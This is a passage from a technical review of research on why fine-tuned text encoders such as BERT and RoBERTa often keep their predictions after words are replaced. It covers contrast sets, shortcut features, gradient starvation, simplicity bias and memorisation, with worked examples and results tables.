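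| Transformation | What it does | MNLI | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 79.1 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 76.9 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Shuffle | Reorders the words at random | 79.4 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| CopySort | Copies one text, sorts it and uses it as the other | 90.5 | 81.3 | – |
| Replace | Swaps the least important half of the tokens for random ones | 63.0 | 51.9 | 78.1 |
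| Repeat | Swaps the least important half for copies of an important token | 49.7 | 68.5 | 81.3 |
| Drop | Deletes the least important half | 69.4 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| CopyOne | Reduces one text to the most important token of the other | 80.4 | 83.7 | – |
| PBSMT | Generates text with a crude translation system that has seen examples of only one label | 57.0 | 65.6 | 75.2 |
| Labels chosen at random | | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

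Replace, which uses random tokens and tries them only once, comes closest to the control that GradObstinate lacks. It kept the output on about half of SNLI examples, 19 points above chance. The margin was 30 points on MNLI and 28 on SST-2, but on the paraphrase dataset MRPC the rate was 56.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Even at the SNLI rate, ten independent tries would succeed at least once on 99.9% of inputs. The rate also depended somewhat on the encoder, ranging on MNLI from 56.5% for the smaller BERT to 64.2% for the larger RoBERTa.

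Replace is an imperfect control because it changes half of the text instead of one word, and because it is designed to keep the tokens that most affect the model's prediction, which aren't always the ones a reader would choose. In "old-form moviemaking at its best", random tokens replaced "best" and most of the other words, and RoBERTa still output "positive" with a probability of 99.98%.

Crowd workers judged 91% of the Replace sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of unedited ones. When workers tried to label 450 NLI examples drawn from all nine transformations, they recovered the original label in 35% of cases, which is about chance. They recovered it in 77% of unedited examples.

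RoBERTa also assigned very high probabilities to the labels it chose. With Replace, the average was between 93% and nearly 100% on all five datasets. For MNLI hypotheses with their words sorted alphabetically, it was about 95%. Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should choose more or less at random on such text and give each label a similar probability. Their argument seems stronger for the probabilities than for the labels, because when no label is correct, keeping the same one isn't an error, but giving it a probability of 95% is unjustified.

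The results for sorted and shuffled text are also weak evidence about whether RoBERTa ignores particular words, since the text still contains all the original words. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled MNLI text, it scored 84.6% on ordinary examples, compared with 87.3% after normal training. Evidently, the model can learn most of what it needs for this dataset without word order.

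Gupta and colleagues gave RoBERTa a way to decline by adding an "invalid" label and training the model on examples of all nine transformations. It then recognised 97% of the damaged MNLI texts and 98% of the damaged SNLI texts. Its accuracy on ordinary examples fell by about two points on MNLI and didn't change on SNLI. Rejecting any output below a certain probability worked much worse, catching 58% of the damaged texts on MNLI.

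Calibration brings a model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. Three standard calibration methods hardly changed how often RoBERTa kept its output. One of them, temperature scaling, could not have changed any label, because it divides all the scores by the same number.

So part of the effect comes from forcing a model to label every input. But the extra label did not give RoBERTa a general ability to recognise nonsense. After training only on text with random tokens, it detected 99% of new examples of that kind but only 19% of texts with half their tokens deleted.

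Deletion can produce nonsense even when nobody sets out to do so. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method called input reduction, which removes the least important word, checks that the output is still the same, and repeats. The importance of word i is the fall in the probability of the original output y when that word is missing:

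g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Feng and colleagues approximated this with gradients and tried removing words in several orders to find the shortest possible text. Their language models were recurrent networks from before BERT. They reduced SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

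People's score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the shortened questions. On SNLI, they averaged 47% across the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing, so some fragments still carried information about the label.

Input reduction has the same weaknesses as GradObstinate, because it searches for text that keeps the output, and the text it finds often has no right answer. One of its examples is harder to dismiss. A passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, although it is the only word in the question that distinguishes the two answers. The model still answered Stanford, and its probability for the start of that answer rose from 0.90 to 0.92.

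Feng and colleagues blame the training objective, which gives a model no reason to lower its probabilities on incomplete text. They therefore fine-tuned their models further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary training examples and the second covers shortened ones, x̃. H is entropy, which is highest when all outputs are equally probable, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. After this training, input reduction could shorten SQuAD questions only to about five words on average, and the Tesla question only to "spend Astor money on?". Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Training on randomly shortened text did not produce this improvement. Gupta and colleagues used a similar entropy term with RoBERTa, and the share of unchanged outputs on damaged text fell to an average of 35%.

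### Labels that rest on many words

A fluent edit with a clear new meaning can also leave the old label correct. Suppose a review contains four favourable phrases, each adding 2 to the score for "positive", for a total of 8. If an edit makes one phrase equally unfavourable, its contribution drops to −2 and the total to 4. The model still answers "positive", which is correct because the review is still mostly favourable.

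Reversing the sentiment of a real review can take a lot of rewriting. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give the example of a negative review from IMDb, a dataset of film reviews. To make it positive, an editor changed "promising" to "perfect" and "copious" to "hilarious", and rewrote the phrases about the film's failure.

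*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) compared 76 of these human edits with edits by an algorithm that looks for small changes to flip a model's output. The human and algorithmic edits changed similar amounts of text but generally in different places, so a review's label seems to depend on several passages.

This makes success rates on sentiment tasks especially hard to interpret. The argument is weaker for NLI and question answering, where a single noun or name often determines the correct output.

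### Tests whose new labels people checked

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to test models near the point where the correct label changes. Researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its authors, made small edits to its test examples by hand, mostly to change the correct output. They chose the edits without using a model and recorded the new correct output, so these tests largely avoid the problems of repeated tries and missing labels.

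The table shows results for all ten datasets. Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right. The other two columns use each dataset's usual score, so their values can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset and task | Model | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
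| BoolQ, yes/no questions | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| ROPES, reasoning about situations | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Quoref, who or what a phrase refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| DROP, questions involving numbers | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, statements about images | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
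| MATRES, order of events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English, grammatical structure | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples weren't simply harder. Gardner and colleagues tested people on four datasets, and human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref.

BERT was wrong on 15.8% of the edited IMDb reviews. There are only two labels, so a model that gets the original right and the edited version wrong has given the same answer to both. At most 15.8% of the reviews therefore meet the strict definition of undersensitivity. The consistency scores need careful interpretation because any kind of mistake lowers them. If BERT's errors on the two versions of each review were independent, its consistency would be about 79%, close to the actual 77.8%. RoBERTa's very low consistency on MC-TACO partly reflects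 its score of only 38% on the original examples.

The clearest failure involved the grammatical parser, which isn't a fine-tuned BERT-type encoder. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Although there were only two plausible choices, the parser got both versions right in 17.3% of cases. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost never changed its choice in response to the words after the preposition.

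Many of these edits change more than one word, and some add a step of reasoning, so the drops in score don't measure undersensitivity to single words. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) introduced a set of NLI pairs in which the two sentences differ by only one word. The best systems of the time did poorly on it, but BERT did far better. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019), the smaller version of BERT scored 92.2% on this set and the larger one 94.2%, compared with 84.2% and 85.8% on ordinary MNLI examples. BERT therefore wrongly ignored the changed word in at most 8% of the pairs.

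Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose examples on which RoBERTa was especially likely to ignore an edit. For the NLI test, they took SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words and short phrases. One researcher then rewrote the premise to change the correct label, and the other labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

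RoBERTa got 73% of the 300 edited pairs right on average, although the unchanged hypothesis still favoured the old label. In another 300 examples, the researchers edited the hypothesis, and the task was to judge whether an added sentence made it more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of those right. A model that only counted words and short phrases scored 16% on the first set and 24% on the second.

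### How much of the effect survives

When people check the new labels and nobody searches for replacements that fool the model, models wrongly keep their answer far less often than the headline rates imply. BERT does so at most about 8% of the time on one-word NLI edits and 16% on rewritten reviews. RoBERTa does so at most about 25% of the time in Srikanth and Rudinger's two-label task, where any wrong answer is the old label. Its failure rate on Chaturvedi and colleagues' hand-edited CoQA stories is similar, at 28%.

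The comparison is inexact because GradObstinate's 95% on SNLI came from DistilBERT, a smaller model than those in the NLI tests with checked labels, and because those tests cover only certain kinds of edit. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a failure but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can label every possible edit. Even so, the gap between 95% and 8% is so large that most of GradObstinate's successes on SNLI are probably not cases where the model kept an answer that the edit had made wrong.

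The remaining errors are too uneven for testing alone to explain them. In Srikanth and Rudinger's NLI examples, RoBERTa was right 90% of the time when the correct label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% of the time when it changed from neutral to entailment. Each figure comes from 50 examples, and labels in the second group may have been harder to agree on. But the same two people wrote and checked the edits in both groups, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

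## Shortcut features as the cause

These uneven errors would make sense if an encoder relies mostly on a few cues. Editing a cue would change the output, while editing any other word would leave it unchanged, even if that word determines the correct label. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut feature if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. In NLI, negative words such as "nobody" are a strong sign of contradiction, so a model that learns this can often output the right label without comparing the two sentences.

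### A classifier with one strong cue

Consider an invented NLI classifier that uses only the hypothesis. It has a weight for every pairing of a word with a label, and the score of label k is the sum of the weights of the words present:

z_k = Σ_i w_k(word i)

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose training has produced these weights.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
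|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | −1.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| somebody | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| dancing | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| swimming | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The premise is "Two women are dancing in a park", and the original hypothesis is "Nobody is dancing". The three score columns below are in the same order as the weights.

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Output | Correct label |
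|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is dancing | −0.8 | −1.1 | 4.1 | Contradiction (98.7%) | Contradiction |
| Nobody is swimming | −1.1 | −0.7 | 4.2 | Contradiction (98.8%) | Neutral |
| Somebody is dancing | 1.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Entailment (77.7%) | Entailment |

Changing the verb makes the correct label neutral, since other people in the park may or may not be swimming. But it moves each score by at most 0.4, which is too little to overcome contradiction's lead of about 5. The probability of contradiction rises slightly, as the probability of the old answer did in some of the experiments with real encoders. Replacing "nobody" with "somebody" lowers the contradiction score by 4.5, and the output changes.

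The classifier gets the first and third hypotheses right without using the premise, so a test set of similar pairs would not expose the problem. An encoder does receive the premise, and how a word affects its scores can depend on the surrounding words. According to the shortcut explanation, fine-tuning still leaves the encoder behaving much like this classifier on many inputs.

### Why training allows it

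The cross-entropy loss on "Nobody is dancing" is −log 0.987, or about 0.013. Checking the verb against the premise could lower the loss by at most that amount, and the loss doesn't otherwise penalise a model for not using the verb.

Jacobsen and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They use a network that loses no information about its input x and split its final vector into the scores z_s, which determine the output, and a remainder z_n, which the classifier doesn't use. The information about the label y then divides into two parts:

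I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy training directly increases only the information about the label that the model's output scores carry. If one cue determines every training label, scores based on that cue alone can carry all the label information that the training data require. The information left out of the scores may include other evidence for the label, but that evidence adds nothing on the training data, and the scores lack it when the cue disappears.

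Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the digit. An image classifier trained on these images made no training errors. When they removed the pixel from the test images, its error rate was 73.8%, although the digits were intact. In another experiment, the background texture revealed the digit during training. When they assigned textures at random in the test images, the error rate was 87.8%.

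The gradient helps to explain why a model doesn't go on to learn the other evidence later in training. For the invented classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight linking a word in the hypothesis to label k is

∂L/∂w_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Before training, each label has a probability of 1/3, so the gradient for "dancing" and contradiction is −0.667. Once "nobody" has raised the probability of contradiction to 98.7%, the gradient is −0.013, about fifty times smaller. From then on, hypotheses containing "nobody" have little effect on the weights of their verbs.

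*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". It analyses a class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some, and shows that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Any particular verb is probably rare in an NLI dataset, while a few negative words recur throughout.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, went further and showed that the weaker feature can end up with less influence even when training has finished. Their theorem covers a very wide network with two possible labels, whose output is approximately a linear function of its parameters, and training that includes a penalty on large weights. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the data, and let z₂* be the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. If feature 1 is stronger and the two features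 are weakly coupled, so that they share some examples, then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Making the strong feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weak one. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network could therefore fail to respond to input changes that matter to the task.

They tested the idea on coloured digits, where the label was whether the digit was at least 5. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. A network classified 91.1% of training images correctly but only 23.7% of test images, while the same kind of network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. Penalising large output scores instead of large weights raised test accuracy to 68.4%, and the network then used shape as well as colour. That fits the theory, because keeping the output scores small prevents the gradients from shrinking. However, they had deliberately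 made a quarter of the labels wrong, so colour was a better guide than shape in training. They also used the test images to choose the training settings.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided the first of these complications by building datasets in which each of several features predicted the label perfectly. They defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. Their simplest feature needed one piece, while the others needed four because the two labels alternated across five bands.

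To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled a feature by replacing its value in each example with the value from another example chosen at random. They measured the effect with AUC, which shows how well the network's scores separate the two labels (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). AUC fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the complex ones, which hardly altered the scores. This happened even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When the training data lacked the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so difficulty alone can't explain why the earlier networks ignored them.

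The networks relied on simple features even when this made them less accurate. In one dataset, they could have reached 95% accuracy with the simple feature and 100% with the complex ones, but they still used only the simple one. Shah and colleagues think this bias explains why image classifiers can give the same output after an edit changes what an image shows.

In the invented NLI classifier, the presence of "nobody" is a simple feature in roughly this sense, because the classifier can use it with a single weight. Whether the verb agrees with the premise depends on two words at once, so a sum of separate word weights can't capture it.

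It's less clear how far these results apply to fine-tuned encoders. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias use partly artificial datasets because features are hard to define in real data. The networks in these experiments also learned their tasks from scratch, whereas an encoder has already learned a good deal about words before fine-tuning begins.

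A more basic difference is that cues in real text are imperfect. If "nobody" sometimes appears in a neutral pair, the model's loss on that pair is large, and so is the gradient. The model can reduce that loss by learning to compare the sentences or by memorising the exceptions. Under gradient starvation, we should therefore expect an encoder to use verbs less when a strong cue is present, but not to ignore them everywhere.

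### Cues in the datasets

NLI datasets contain cues partly because of how their creators collected them. According to *HypoNLI* (2020), crowd workers for SNLI and MNLI received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to match. Someone who has to write many contradictions will tend to develop habits, and adding a negative word is an easy one.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only their words and two-word phrases, yet performed well on both datasets tested. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

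Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a similar classifier on MNLI. It scored 54.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It would get this score by recognising the label for about 31% of pairs and guessing the rest. A more powerful model would probably find cues in more pairs.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to produce a dataset with fewer cues, ANLI, by having annotators write hypotheses to fool strong models over three rounds. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of RoBERTa with and without the premise. Both versions were trained on ANLI alone.

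| Test set | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 83.5 | 47.0 |
| MNLI | 86.3 | 51.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 71.3 | 51.0 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 43.3 | 42.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |

Adding the premise raised this RoBERTa model's score on MNLI by 34 points, so the model can't have been relying on the hypothesis alone. On the last two rounds of ANLI, adding the premise made almost no difference, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the test sets.

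A hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model given both sentences may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are a better test of whether it does. A model that used only the hypothesis would have given the same label before and after each edit, but RoBERTa got 73% of the edited pairs right.

Another cue is the number of words the two sentences share. Sentences that follow from a premise often repeat its words, so a model can learn to output entailment whenever the overlap is high. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. "The singer thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the singer" would be such a pair, and the first doesn't entail the second. An earlier test instead reduced the overlap by adding "and true is true" to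 hypotheses, which doesn't change the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis summarise the HANS finding as showing that NLI models rely heavily on overlap.

HANS, often cited as evidence for shortcuts in general, gives less support to the claim that shortcuts make models undersensitive to replaced words. Replacing a word in the hypothesis usually reduces its overlap with the premise, so a model that relies on overlap should become less likely to output entailment, especially if the hypothesis is short. Reliance on overlap explains much better why a model would ignore a change in word order, or a replacement that already appears in the premise.

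A dataset built to remove one cue can also contain another. PAWS-QQP is a paraphrase dataset made of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, often in a different order, so word overlap is of little use for predicting the label. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, found that the distance between the swapped words predicts it. A linear classifier given only this distance scored 71.3%, while fine-tuned BERT scored 80.1% and RoBERTa 90.8%. BERT's score alone isn't enough to tell whether it learned more than the distance.

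### Necessary and sufficient features

Unlike many other shortcut features, "nobody" is one that a good model should use. Whether a model should use a feature depends on whether the feature is necessary or sufficient for the label. A feature is necessary if changing it alone would change the correct label, and sufficient if it guarantees the label whatever the rest of the text contains.

In the pair about dancing, "nobody" is necessary for the contradiction, because replacing it with "somebody" produces an entailment. It isn't sufficient, because "Nobody is swimming" is neutral, so the verb is necessary too. The invented classifier wrongly treats "nobody" as sufficient, so its output doesn't depend on the verb. Undersensitivity in general can be described as a case where the replaced word is necessary for the correct label but not for the model's output.

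Other cues are neither necessary nor sufficient for the correct label. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that text length acts as a shortcut in datasets for detecting fake news and sarcasm. Length has no bearing on whether a story is false, so a model should ignore it. The paper also explains that an ordinary evaluation does not reveal the problem because the training and test examples come from one dataset and contain the shortcut equally often.

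A model that ignored "nobody" would be worse at NLI, because it needs to combine the word with the verb and the premise. This is a problem for debiasing methods that reduce a model's use of predictive cues. Results from hypothesis-only models can't show whether an encoder combines the words correctly, because an encoder that does so gives the same output on most ordinary examples as one that uses "nobody" alone.

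### Removing whole classes of words

Most of these results are from 2018 to 2021, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide newer evidence about the same encoders. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa on ordinary MNLI text and then removed every noun from the test pairs. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. To compare datasets, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

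R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean and s_pert are the accuracies before and after the removal, and c is chance accuracy. RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over chance without nouns and 81% without verbs. BERT kept almost the same proportion as RoBERTa without nouns, with its accuracy falling from 83.9% to 70.2%.

RoBERTa's accuracies on MNLI with and without the nouns add up to 160.6%, so it must have given the correct label both times on at least 60.6% of pairs. Removing the nouns therefore didn't change the label for most pairs. Replacing a noun still might, because the new noun may conflict with the premise, whereas a missing noun leaves a gap.

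On RTE, a small NLI dataset with two labels, the same type of encoder kept only 19% of its advantage without nouns. The larger RoBERTa kept 24% on ANLI, but it had different training data and averaged only 56.1% accuracy on intact ANLI pairs. Both comparisons suggest that whether an encoder needs the nouns depends heavily on the dataset.

Results outside NLI support this. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to rate how similar two sentences are, it depended on nouns as much as the older encoders did. Without nouns, the correlation between its ratings and people's fell from 89.2 to 53.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. RoBERTa's fell from 89.9 to 55.8.

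After fine-tuning on MNLI pairs with all the nouns removed, RoBERTa scored 85.8% on intact pairs, only two points below its normal result. Fine-tuning on this dataset evidently does little to make a model learn how nouns affect the label, although an encoder may have already learned a good deal about them in pretraining.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then looked for a direct link with cues, using eight large language models instead of encoders. Two other language models wrote new hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, leaving 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues.

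With the nouns removed, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs and 37% to 57% on the others. The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not" and "never". The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. Each model showed this reversal. The comparison is imperfect because most pairs had only one annotator and the hypotheses without cues were longer.

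The same link was less consistent on MNLI itself. Without nouns, three of the models lost less accuracy on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on other pairs, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more.

These language models had no fine-tuning for NLI in the experiment, so fine-tuning on MNLI can't be the only reason that a model does well without nouns. The remaining words carry information about the label, and a capable model can use it. All eight models also scored at least 93% on intact pairs without the cues, so they could evidently draw the inference from the whole text, even though they used cues when some of it was missing. RoBERTa's results on Srikanth and Rudinger's edited pairs suggest that the same may often be true of encoders.

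### Replacing the most important word

The success of GradObstinate is hard to reconcile with the claim that encoders base their answers on a few cues. On that view, the word with the highest attribution should often be the main cue, so replacing it should matter most. GradObstinate replaces this word and still leaves the output unchanged for about 95% of SNLI inputs.

One possibility is that a text contains several cues for the same label, so the classifier can keep its answer even when the most important one is replaced. Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is dancing because everyone is asleep", and the invented classifier gives "asleep" weights of −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5 for entailment, neutral and contradiction. If the other new words have weights of zero, the contradiction score is 6.6, well ahead of the others. Replacing "nobody", the most important word, with a nonsense word whose weights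 are zero reduces that score to 2.6. The next highest score is −0.3, so the classifier still outputs contradiction, with a probability of 91%.

In some real examples, the remaining words still support the original label. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ELECTRA gave a negative label to a review that called a film "an unapologetic mess" whose only saving grace was its ending. Replacing "mess" with "dixon" didn't change the label, but the rest of the review is still unfavourable.

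However, redundant cues seem hard to reconcile with gradient starvation, because a model shouldn't have several cues to fall back on if learning one prevents it from learning others. Both can occur if each cue often appears alone in the training data, since examples with "asleep" but not "nobody" still produce a large gradient for "asleep". But the more cues an encoder has learned, the less accurate it is to say that its answers depend on only a few.

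Another possibility is that the word with the highest attribution isn't the one whose replacement would matter most. Integrated gradients divides the output among the words, but it doesn't measure what happens when one word changes and the rest stay. The two can differ even in a very small example. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. On the way from the baseline to the real input, f rises until each input reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives each input an attribution of 0.5, and together they account for the whole output. Yet setting either one to 0 leaves f at 1. The attributions are correct by the method's own definition, but they don't predict the effect of a single replacement.

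Wang and colleagues' examples include some surprising targets. In one, the premise is that an Asian man is aiming a gun at a high altitude, and the hypothesis is "An Asian man is surfing". The highest-ranked word was "Asian". The search replaced it with "pi", and DistilBERT still output contradiction. A reader would attribute the contradiction to "surfing". The example can't show whether the ranking picked the wrong word or DistilBERT wasn't using the evidence a reader would use.

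The replacement may also supply the same cue as the original word. In the invented classifier, "never" could have much the same weights as "nobody", and a search through the whole vocabulary for words that preserve the output would tend to find it. Even a weak cue may be enough. Without "nobody", the hypothesis "Nobody is dancing" has nearly equal scores of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. A replacement with a weight of 0.2 for contradiction and zero for the other labels makes contradiction the output again.

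In that case the probability of contradiction would fall from 98.7% to about 39%. This would count as a success in an experiment that records only the label, even though nearly all the evidence for the label is gone. So GradObstinate's results are fairly easy to reconcile with the shortcut explanation, but only because the search makes a replaced cue look unimportant.

In the transfer tests, DistilBERT usually kept its output on SNLI even with replacements found for ALBERT on paraphrases. No search had selected those replacements to support an NLI label, so replacements that carry the old cue can't explain most of the unchanged outputs. Redundant cues could explain them, and so could target words that had little effect on the output in the first place.

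Redundant cues in the hypothesis can't explain why DistilBERT so often kept its output after ten replacements, because most SNLI hypotheses by then had none of their original words left. In those cases the unchanged label must have come from the premise, the replacements themselves, or a tendency to output a particular label for nonsense.

Replacing "not" changed DistilBERT's output on SNLI far more often than replacing "people" did, which is the clearest sign that cue words have a special role. The shortcut explanation predicts this difference because "not" is so closely associated with contradiction. But a model that used "not" properly would show much the same difference.

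## Memorised examples and memorised correlations

A shortcut feature recurs in many training examples. Training sets also contain examples whose labels no recurring feature explains, such as a sarcastic review or a mislabelled sentence pair, and a large network can fit these by memorising their labels individually. An encoder might therefore keep its answer after a word changes because the edited text still resembles a memorised example. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models*, the paper that introduced GradObstinate, tentatively suggests that memorisation explains one of its results.

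"Memorisation" can mean at least three things here. A model may have stored the label of one particular training text. It may have learned that a word or phrase often occurs with a certain label across many texts. Or it may have learned a fact in pretraining, such as who sculpted a famous tombstone, and give that fact as its answer however the question or passage is changed. Some researchers also use the word for a language model's ability to reproduce its training text exactly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists this sense separately from the memorisation of labels.

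A memorised correlation is just a shortcut feature if the word isn't what the task is about. The results for models given only the hypothesis apply to it directly. Stored examples and stored facts are different explanations and need their own evidence.

### Measuring whether a model has memorised an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of a label by asking what happens when the example is missing from the training data. Let A be a training procedure, S a dataset, and x_i and y_i the text and label of example i. The memorisation score is

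mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S without example i]

The probabilities come from the randomness in training, such as the starting values of the output layer.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, give an SNLI pair that DistilBERT had memorised strongly. The premise is that an older man in a white shirt is playing a keyboard, the hypothesis is that a man is playing the piano, and the label is entailment. Suppose (with invented counts) that 96 of 100 models trained on the full dataset output entailment for this pair, but only 31 of 100 do so when the pair is left out. The score is then 0.96 − 0.31 = 0.65. For a pair like "A boy is wearing a red towel standing on the beach" and "A person is at the beach", nearly every model would output entailment either way, so the score would be about zero.

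Exact duplicates can hide memorisation from this measure. If the dataset contained the keyboard pair twice, removing one copy would make little difference, so the score would be close to zero even if every model had stored the label.

Estimating each score directly with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained only a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those that weren't.

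Feldman and Zhang applied this method to image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training examples had scores of at least 0.3. They also measured how much each training image affected the output on each test image. For 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, a single memorised training image made a substantial difference.

### What a changed word does to a stored label

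Suppose a model had stored the keyboard pair as a whole and could retrieve its label only from the exact text. Replacing "piano" with "drums" would break the match, and the model would have to rely on what it had learned from other examples. For a strongly memorised example, that usually gives a different label, so this kind of memorisation would make the model more sensitive to changed words.

The same point follows from the definition. Let a be the probability that the model gives the stored label on the original text, and q the probability that an edit prevents it from retrieving that label. If the edit has no other effect, the probability of the stored label afterwards is

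(1 − q) · a + q · (a − mem) = a − q · mem

With a = 0.96 and mem = 0.65, the probability falls to 0.31 if every edit prevents retrieval (q = 1), but only to about 0.90 if one edit in ten does (q = 0.1). Memorised examples can therefore produce undersensitivity only if q is small, which requires that the model can retrieve the label from a fragment of the text.

Whether the model keeps its answer after the edit depends on which fragment of the memorised example triggers the stored label. If the trigger is "keyboard" and "piano" together, replacing "piano" breaks the match. If "keyboard" and "playing" are enough, the model still answers entailment when the hypothesis says that the man is playing the drums, which is wrong. The trigger might also be overall similarity to the memorised example, and the edit leaves 16 of the keyboard pair's 17 words unchanged.

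Memorised examples, memorised correlations and memorised facts lead to different predictions.

| | Stored examples | Stored correlations | Stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged outputs on training and unseen texts | More on training texts | About equal | About equal |
| Effect of repetition in the data | One example may be enough, but copies should help | More repetition gives a stronger link | Facts that appear often in pretraining text have more effect |
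| Models with different training data | Little in common | Similar if the datasets contain the same correlation | Similar if the models learned the same facts in pretraining |

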